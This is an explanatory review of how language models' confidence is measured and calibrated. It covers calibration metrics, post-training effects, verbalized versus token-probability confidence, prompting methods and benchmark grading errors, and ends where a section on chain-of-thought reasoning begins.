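# Prompting language models for calibrated confidence: reasoning about the question versus judging the answer

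## Calibrated confidence and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions fluently whether or not the answer is right. A reader who cannot check every answer would like the model to also give the probability that its answer is correct, usually called its confidence. A model is calibrated when, over many answers, its confidence matches the share that are right. Companies that build models can train them to be calibrated, but everyone else has to rely on the prompt. The two main ways to do so are to have the model reason about the question before it gives a number, or to show it a finished answer and ask how likely that answer is to be right.

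Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration by counting. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should turn out correct. If $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and neither outcome refutes a confidence of 0.8. It is also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong. A model that is right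 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 1 is more accurate but worse calibrated. The first model lacks discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A prompt can improve calibration without changing discrimination, or the reverse.

### Three scores on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions. It gives five of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. Its accuracy is 0.6 and its average confidence is 0.75.

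Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. The 0.9 bin has accuracy 0.8, a gap of 0.1, and the 0.6 bin has accuracy 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15. The model is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both bins.

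The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The four right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing it by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225, where lower scores are better.

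AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 12 pairs the right answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, in 2 the values are reversed, and in 10 they are tied. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

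The same ten answers can be given different confidence scores. One variant replaces 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4, the shares of answers at each level that were correct. Another gives every answer 0.6, the model's overall accuracy.

| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, the true shares | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
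| 0.6 throughout | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last row shows why ECE alone is not enough to judge a method. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so ECE is zero. But AUROC is exactly 0.5, no better than chance, because right and wrong answers all have the same confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a system that guesses at random between two options and reports 50% confidence each time.

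The Brier score does catch the difference, because it is a proper scoring rule: reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. The two terms on the right also split the score into a part for miscalibration and a part for whatever uncertainty the confidence levels leave unresolved. In the first row of the table the split is 0.025 plus 0.20. The constant forecast has no miscalibration, but its second term is 0.24, and it ends up with the worst Brier score of the three.

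ECE figures from different papers are only loosely comparable. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, others use 10 bins with equal numbers of answers, and Tian and colleagues describe their gaps as squared. Wide bins can hide calibration errors. A model that gives 0.9 to half its answers and 0.5 to the rest, and is right on 70% of each half, has an ECE of 0.2 with two bins and 0 with one. With small samples, even a perfectly calibrated model can show a gap, because five answers at 0.9 can have an accuracy of 0.8 or 1.0 but never 0.9. Some papers also report an "AUC" that is not AUROC. Tian and colleagues use the term for the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.

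### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This is the only confidence signal available without asking the model for one. It works best when a single token is the whole answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It works less well in free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one wording is not the probability of the answer.

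Vote frequency avoids this problem by sampling many replies to the same question, grouping them by meaning, and using the share that agree with an answer as its confidence. It takes one model call per sample, and it treats disagreement as a sign of doubt, which is a mistake when a question has several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions on which 18 of 20 sampled replies are right. When the model is asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, all 18 right replies are acetaminophen, so its confidence is 0.9. When the model is asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, 6 are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, so the confidence in acetaminophen is 0.3.

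The third source is verbalized confidence, where the model writes "80%" or "very likely" in its text. It requires no access to the model's internals and no repeated calls. It is also a different quantity from the other two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, so a calibration result means little without knowing which signal the researchers scored.

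People who use a closed model, one available only through its maker's website or programming interface, often can't choose how to measure its confidence. A chat window gives them only text, and the programming interface may not provide token probabilities. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had to approximate answer probabilities by drawing ten samples per question, because many of the models they tested did not expose the actual probabilities. Access has not improved much since. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message that token probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, and describes the error as expected for GPT-5-series models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language documentation page on calling Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists the request for token probabilities as ignored and limits each request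 to one reply, so drawing twenty samples takes twenty requests.

### What training does to calibration

In the first and largest stage of training, a base model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people like, using worked examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that raters prefer. The first stage is surprisingly good for calibration, but post-training often is not.

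The early evidence came from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were well calibrated when the options were lettered and the model only had to pick one. The result depended on the format, since replacing an option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. The RLHF models they tested looked miscalibrated.

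Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, extended the question to open answers. They drew 50 replies per question, used a second model or simple text matching to group them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. They did this in more than 650 evaluations, with open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four datasets of trivia and mathematics. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly all well calibrated, the smallest included. Many post-trained models were overconfident. (Chain of thought, written reasoning before the answer, disturbed calibration on the mathematics questions even in base models.)

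They attribute this calibration to the loss used in next-token training, which is itself a proper scoring rule. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to one answer on a class of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from that answer would lower the loss, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing, and it no longer applies once training maximizes a reward instead. A comparison within one model family fits this account. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version further tuned with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the preferred one of two answers, was significantly worse. The paper admits that the theory has gaps, and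 the experiments did not test written confidence. They do show that the distribution of answers a base model produces contains useful information about uncertainty.

The token probabilities of more recent open models show the same loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They scored the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points, and the chat format that users see added another 2.7 points to ECE. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma.

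Post-training covers several procedures, though, and they affect confidence differently. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems. They tested whether token-level confidence before any reasoning separated the problems a model would solve from those it would not. The starting model had an average AUROC of 0.59. Imitating a stronger model's solutions lowered it to 0.53. Distillation, in which the stronger model supplied token-by-token targets on the smaller model's own attempts, raised it to 0.64. Reinforcement learning on correct final answers lowered it to 0.32, which is worse than guessing because the model tended to be more confident on the problems it failed. Some of the benchmarks are small, but the gap between distillation and reinforcement learning was widest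 on MATH500, the largest of them.

It is hard to tell from developers' documents how far any of this holds for the newest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed, is the standard way to correct miscalibrated token probabilities. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and softmax turns the logits $\mathbf{z}$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant $T$ before this step, so the confidence becomes $\hat{q}=\max_k \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T)_k$. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. One chooses the $T$ that makes the known answers to a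 held-out set of questions most likely. Scaling does not change which option ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. It cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the miscalibration of their RLHF models with a temperature of 2.5, and *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) still uses the method as a baseline for preference-tuned models.

Temperature scaling also works on written probabilities, and Tian and colleagues used it that way. For a plain right-or-wrong probability, $T=2$ turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, and so 0.9 into 0.75. But no temperature moves a probability across 0.5, so the method can't lower the 0.6 answers in the invented set to 0.4, the rate at which they were right. Platt scaling, an older related method, adds an offset that makes this possible. In that set, dividing all the odds by 2.25 happens to turn 0.9 into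 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4 exactly. Both methods need labelled answers to questions of the same kind.

### What the number is for

One use Guo and colleagues had in mind was medical diagnosis, where control should pass to a doctor when the program's confidence is low. Deferring to a person, declining to answer and choosing which answers to check are the same decision with different losses. Suppose checking an answer takes 9 minutes and always catches a mistake, while a missed mistake loses an hour. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of error exceeds 9/60, so a user who trusts the model's confidence would check every answer below 0.85. The model in the worked example gives 0.9 to half its answers, so its user would leave those unchecked. But only 80% of them are right, so skipping the check loses an average of 12 minutes per answer, and the user should have checked them. Good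 discrimination would help this user check the answers most likely to be wrong first, but they would need calibration to know when to stop checking.

The same logic gives a rule for abstaining. If a system answers only when its calibrated confidence is at least $1-q$, its error rate on the questions it answers should be at most $q$. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that this held approximately across several models and benchmarks, after correcting the confidence with labelled data. The raw scores would have worked poorly for this rule. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, so no cutoff could separate those answers.

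### Two ways to ask

Without labelled data or token probabilities, what remains is to ask better. Take the question of which metal the chemist Humphry Davy isolated first, sodium or potassium. (It was potassium, by a few days, in 1807.)

In the first family, instance-level reasoning, the model works on the question before or while it gives its confidence. For example, a prompt might be: "Recall what you can about both discoveries, consider the evidence for each metal, then give your answer and the probability that it is right." The model then gives its reasoning, answer and probability in one response. Some versions ask for written reasoning, and others ask for a list of rival answers with a probability for each.

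In the second family, post-hoc self-assessment, the model first answers the question alone, for example with "potassium". A second prompt contains the question and that answer, followed by "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" The model can reply with a number or with a verdict of true or false. P(True), introduced by Kadavath and colleagues, is the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when giving its verdict. When token probabilities are unavailable, sampling the verdict repeatedly can approximate P(True).

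Reasoning before answering can change both the answer and the stated confidence, so a lower ECE may come from better answers, more realistic confidence, or both. Judging the answer afterwards can change only the confidence. Wang and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between single-turn and double-turn methods, as do Tian and colleagues between one-stage and two-stage prompts, but the match is loose. One of Tian and colleagues' two-stage prompts belongs to both families, because the model reasons step by step, answers, and then rates the answer with its own reasoning still in view.

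Both families usually estimate confidence from the current question alone, with no record of how earlier estimates turned out. This is one-shot inference, which is different from one-shot prompting, where the prompt includes one worked example. If only 60 of a model's last hundred answers at "90%" confidence were right, its input for the next question does not include that result.

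## What models report when asked for a confidence number

The simplest way to get a confidence number from a language model is to ask for it along with the answer: "Give your answer and the probability that it is correct." This takes one call and adds a few words to the output. Almost every other prompting method needs more calls or a longer output, so the plain request is the baseline they have to improve on.

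### The two founding studies

Tian and colleagues tested whether the probabilities chat models write out are better calibrated than their token probabilities, which post-training had damaged. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The plain prompt asked for a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. Other versions asked for several guesses, moved the confidence to a second turn, or replaced the number with a phrase. For comparison, they sampled each question ten times and measured confidence by how often an answer appeared. They had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether each response was equivalent to the reference answer, because exact matching would have rejected correct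 answers with unexpected wording.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, used questions that depend more on reasoning. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, a small open model, on eight datasets. Two contain school mathematics problems, two test common sense, two involve working out dates or counting objects, and two come from the law and business ethics parts of MMLU. In their plain prompt, they told the model to read the question and give an answer and its confidence, defining confidence as how likely the answer is to be true.

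Xiong's group also described more elaborate methods, each defined by three choices: what to ask, how to draw repeated answers, and how to combine them. The plain request is the simplest case, with one prompt and one reply. Other prompts can request step-by-step analysis, a confidence for each step, several guesses, or a judgment on a finished answer in a separate chat. Repeated answers can come from the same prompt, from paraphrases of the question, or from prompts with a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ...". The simplest way to combine them is by vote frequency, but each vote can also be weighted by its stated confidence. Suppose three of five replies to the Humphry Davy question are "potassium", with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and two are "sodium", with 0.6 each. Vote frequency gives potassium a confidence of 0.6, while weighting the votes gives 2.6/3.8, or about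 0.68.

### Results for the 2023 models

With the plain request, Xiong and colleagues mostly got confidence values between 80 and 100, usually in multiples of 5. The table gives their averages over the eight datasets, with both scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0 | 32.3 to 82.7 | 51.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.1 | 17.0 to 76.0 | 52.5 |
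| LLaMA 2 70B | 43.6 | 26.2 to 71.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7 | 22.4 to 66.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 8.5 to 31.0 | 62.7 |

GPT-4 did best on both measures, but its AUROC of 62.7 is close to the 50 that guessing would get. Much of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy, because the models' confidence varied little from answer to answer. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $c$, its ECE is $|c-\text{accuracy}|$. A model that always writes 90% therefore has an ECE of 50 points when it is right 40% of the time and 10 points when it is right 80% of the time. Learning more mathematics can lower its ECE without changing how it judges its answers.

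GPT-4 also had both its worst calibration (ECE 31.0) and its best discrimination (AUROC 81.0) on the same dataset, GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its stated confidence was much too high, but it tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. On counting objects, its AUROC was 52.0, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for finding mistakes.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating people, who tend to express confidence in round, high numbers. This explanation fits the pattern, and earlier work found similar habits in the text used to train GPT-like models, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

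The results of Tian and colleagues sound more optimistic because they compared written confidence with another signal from the same model, the share of agreeing samples. The plain request had a lower ECE than this signal in 12 of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. They report in their abstract that written confidence often cut ECE by half, but the plain request did so only on TriviaQA, and only for three of the five models. The larger reductions needed other prompts. The written numbers could still be poorly calibrated, with GPT-4's ECE at 0.024 on TriviaQA but 0.201 on SciQ and 0.350 on TruthfulQA.

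Much of that error was general overconfidence, which temperature scaling can reduce. Fitting one constant to labelled answers reduced GPT-4's ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.084 and Claude 2's from 0.204 to 0.054. This correction doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't make the wrong ones easier to find.

### Where current models stand

On easy factual questions, the plain request now works well for strong models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried it on DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 with 99 TriviaQA questions, after dropping one with a disputed answer. DeepSeek had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.956, while Sonnet had an ECE of 0.048 and an AUROC of 0.937. GPT-4 was already well calibrated on TriviaQA in 2023. The AUROC values are far above those in Xiong's experiment, but the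 questions differ, and the estimates depend on only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet.

Smaller open models still report poorly calibrated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used Tian's plain prompt on five models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Across four question-answering datasets, their stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.433 and an average AUROC of 0.702, so it gave some indication of which answers were right but was far from usable as a probability.

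Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is the best public record of frontier models' stated confidence on hard questions. Scale Labs made the test, which has 2,500 expert-written questions, with the Center for AI Safety. Each model must give a final answer and a confidence. When the test came out in early 2025, models typically had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. As of December 2026, the top-ranked model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%.

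These errors are root-mean-square (RMS) values, which give large gaps more weight than ECE does. The leaderboard does not list average confidence, but the two published numbers limit what it can be. Let $g$ be the stated confidence minus the accuracy in a group of answers with similar confidence. The published error is $E=\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}$, where the bar is an average over all answers. The average of $g$ can't exceed $E$. If no group is underconfident, every $g$ is between 0 and 1, so $g^2\le g$ and the average of $g$ is at least $E^2$. This gives

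$$\text{accuracy}+E^2\;\le\;\text{average confidence}\;\le\;\text{accuracy}+E.$$

The last column of the table applies this to several models. The names and scores of the 2025 models come from *Humanity's Last Exam* results published that year, and those of the other named models come from its February 2026 results.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) | Possible average confidence (%) |
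|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (2025) | 21.64 | 72 | 73–94 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 25.32 | 50 | 50–75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37 | 67 | 69–91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.44 | 46 | 56–80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.90 | 50 | 71–96 |
| Third place, December 2026 | 46.44 | 51 | 72–97 |
| Second place, December 2026 | 46.50 | 20 | 51–67 |
| First place, December 2026 | 54.80 | 39 | 70–94 |

For Google's models, higher accuracy could explain the whole improvement in calibration. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by 24 points and calibration error fell by 22, as one would expect if both models reported roughly the same confidence. The top-ranked model in December may also be nearly as confident as the models of early 2025 but right more often.

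In other cases confidence must have been lower. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had similar accuracy, but GPT-5's error was 17 points smaller. The clearest case is the pair in second and third place in December, which are equally accurate but have possible ranges of confidence that don't overlap. Some models already showed this restraint in 2025. Scale AI (2025) reported that April that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. The lowest error on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025 was 34%, for a model with 20% accuracy, whose average confidence was therefore at most 54%. Sixteen months later only one model on the board has a lower error. Accuracy has improved much more steadily than stated confidence.

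The test probably makes overconfidence look worse than it would be on ordinary questions, because contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several frontier models had failed it. A model that gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated on those questions. On a test built only from the 100 it missed, the same model would show 90% confidence and no right answers. The effect is weaker for newer models, which weren't used to select the questions, but they may share some of the older models' misconceptions.

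Higher accuracy also limits how overconfident a model can be. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answers 80.2% of HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026, so its average confidence there can exceed its accuracy by at most about 20 points.

### Round numbers, scales and phrases

Models newer than those of 2023 still tend to report a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-32B to classify texts and state its confidence. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, the model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed similar clustering, and the clustering persisted in both models whether reasoning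 was on or off.

With so few values, a user has few choices of threshold for accepting answers without checking them. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's SST-2 answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7%, because the model had given no confidence values in between.

Token probabilities, where they are available, can fill in the missing values. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the digits it could have written instead. Merdjanovska's group takes the average over these possibilities. If $P(x_i=d)$ is the probability of digit $d$ in the tens place and $P(x_{i+1}=d)$ its probability in the units place, the new confidence is

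$$\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(x_i=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(x_{i+1}=d).$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Weighting the digits by these probabilities changes the written 95 to 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. This is approximate because the units-digit probabilities depend on which tens digit the model wrote. On SST-2, the method increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. Over four datasets, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer-grained scores were still just as overconfident as the written numbers, with ECE hardly moving from 0.235 to 0.234.

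Any user can change the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Rescaling confidence*, compared scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–100. They also tried scales that start at 20, 40 or 60 and told the model that the lowest number meant no confidence at all. With GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick, confidence scores on the usual 0–100 scale clustered strongly on round numbers, and the coarser or shifted scales changed the pattern.

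A shifted scale helps distinguish a model's estimate of its confidence from a number it writes out of habit. On the scale from 60 to 100, a rating $r$ corresponds to a confidence of $(r-60)/40$, so a model that is 90% sure should write 96. If it writes 90 out of habit, the converted confidence is 0.75. This lower number could improve ECE for an overconfident model without the model judging its answer any better. Tests of a new scale should therefore measure discrimination as well as calibration.

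Asking for phrases is another way to avoid round numbers. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people on social media. Phrases gave a lower ECE than a plain request for a number in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.350 to 0.241 on TruthfulQA but rose from 0.024 to 0.051 on TriviaQA. Claude 2's ECE was higher with phrases on all three datasets.

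How the researchers converted the phrases to probabilities mattered more. When they replaced the survey's probabilities with the accuracy observed for each phrase on separate labelled questions, GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA dropped from 0.241 to 0.082, even though the model's wording hadn't changed. GPT-4's "almost certain" answers had been right less often than the survey's probability for that phrase implied. Like temperature scaling, this correction requires labelled answers. Each prompt also produced its own answers, so part of any difference between phrases and numbers could come from the answers rather than the confidence.

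### Rewording the request for the same answer

Meyer and colleagues removed that ambiguity by keeping each answer fixed and asking about it again. They started with a question about the finished answer, a form of P(True), rather than the plain request. They then tried two new prompts. In one, they asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted that from one. A consistent judge would give the same result each time.

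| Model | New wording | Average change in confidence | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability of being incorrect | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability of being incorrect | 0.066 | 6.1% |

The average changes are small, but they matter near a cutoff. If a company sends every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer, the choice between two equivalent prompts changes that decision for four to nine of the 99 answers. No wording was best for both models. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. With so few wrong answers, differences of that size could be chance. Sonnet's interface also did not let the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, so some of the change in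 its numbers may be ordinary variation between calls. DeepSeek's numbers changed too, even though the researchers ran it at temperature 0, where there is much less of this variation.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of consistency should be scored separately. They ask about the same answer with several equivalent prompts and take the standard deviation of the resulting confidences. They then average it over all answers and subtract the average from 1 to get a robustness score. If three wordings give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for every answer, the standard deviation is about 0.08 and the score is about 0.92. Across nine models, they found that methods with good calibration or discrimination were often not robust to changes in the prompt, or reacted too little to changes in the answer.

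A model that always writes 95% gets a perfect robustness score, but its confidence is useless, so Xia and colleagues also measure whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does. They show why this matters with a simulation in which each question has a random difficulty and several sampled answers, some right and some wrong. A method that uses only the difficulty, and gives every answer to a question the same confidence, has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Both scores look excellent, even though the method doesn't use the answers. It can identify hard questions, but it can't help a user choose between conflicting answers to the same question.

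### How the measurement can reverse a comparison

Researchers have long disagreed about whether written confidence or token probability is the better signal. Kim and Kang show that some of the disagreement may come from where researchers read the token probability. A model computes the probability of an answer given all the text before it, so the same answer can have very different probabilities after different prompts.

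They had each of their five open models answer Tian's plain request, then kept the answer, its written confidence and its mark of right or wrong fixed. They placed the answer after different texts and took the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers would not automatically score lower. In one version the answer followed the bare question. In another it followed the full confidence prompt and the marker "Guess:", where the model had originally written it. They used four datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset.

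After the bare question, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below the written confidence's 0.702. After the confidence prompt, it rose to 0.757, above the written confidence. The models' answers were exactly the same in both cases, yet the choice of prompt would change a paper's recommendation from asking the model for a number to reading the token probabilities. A simple rescaling of the probabilities can't explain the rise in AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank.

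Calibration was just as sensitive to the prompt. After the bare question, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the two signals differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the confidence prompt shifted this difference by an average of 0.287 and changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. The average token score rose from 0.149, which was usually far too low, to 0.732, which was too high in every combination. The prompt that made token probability look better therefore depended partly on how hard the questions were.

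Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short answer. Before Kim and Kang added that instruction, the written number's AUROC was 0.153 higher than that of the answer's probability. With only that instruction added, and no mention of confidence, it was 0.019 lower. Adding the rest of the confidence prompt widened the deficit to 0.055. This is probably because a chat model tends to reply to a bare question with a full sentence, which lowers the probability of a one-word answer even when the model is confident in it. When the prompt asks for a short guess, that probability is more closely related to whether the answer is right.

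This means that a claim that written confidence beats the share of agreeing samples, or the reverse, is hard to interpret without the full prompt used for each. It doesn't directly overturn the 2023 result of Tian and colleagues, who compared the two. The effect also appeared in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. By comparison, switching between four ways of estimating calibration error changed the gap by only 0.005 to 0.027.

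Round confidence numbers can also reverse a ranking of methods because of how researchers draw a curve. One common score is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected, with the least confident answers rejected first. A larger area is better. When many answers have the same confidence, a user can only reject all of them or none, so the curve should move in steps. Many researchers instead connect the points with straight lines, which gives the method credit for cutoffs that don't exist.

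Merdjanovska and colleagues computed both versions for Qwen3-32B. With straight lines, vote frequency from four samples scored 0.808, the plain request 0.758 and the probability of the answer's label token 0.723. With steps, the order reversed, with token probability at 0.723, the plain request at 0.713 and vote frequency at 0.683. Token probability scored the same both ways because it rarely produces ties.

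### Right answers marked wrong

All of these scores depend on answers being graded correctly. If a benchmark marks a correct answer as wrong, the model's measured accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same, and the difference looks like overconfidence.

Meyer and colleagues read every TriviaQA answer that automatic matching had marked wrong. Some were right but worded differently, such as "Hazell" and "James Hazell". In one case the benchmark wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model's answer of eight was correct. They re-marked four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's as correct, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. These changes removed about a third of the apparent errors, raising DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 and Sonnet's from 0.88 to 0.919.

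A few grading errors can greatly worsen an accurate model's Brier score, which is an average of squared errors. A right answer with a confidence of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum being averaged, but 0.9025 if the benchmark marks it wrong. Four such mistakes among 99 answers would raise the score by about 0.036, which is large compared with DeepSeek's corrected score of 0.042. The audit is also biased, because the researchers checked only the answers marked wrong. Wrong answers that the benchmark had accepted still counted as correct, so the corrections could only make the models look better.

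Harder tests are more prone to this problem because few people can check their answers. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a July 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. If so, a model that answered all of those questions correctly with full confidence would have a measured calibration error of about 30 percentage points on them. The exam's makers partly replicated the finding and in September 2026 released an updated version that outside experts helped to correct.

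## Reasoning before stating confidence

The plain request leaves the model almost no room to reason, since it calls for only an answer and a number. Xiong and colleagues had the model reason first because they expected a better understanding of the problem to improve its estimate of how certain it should be. But reasoning also changes the answers, and more correct answers lower the calibration error even if the model still writes "95%" after every answer.

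### Chain of thought and multi-step confidence

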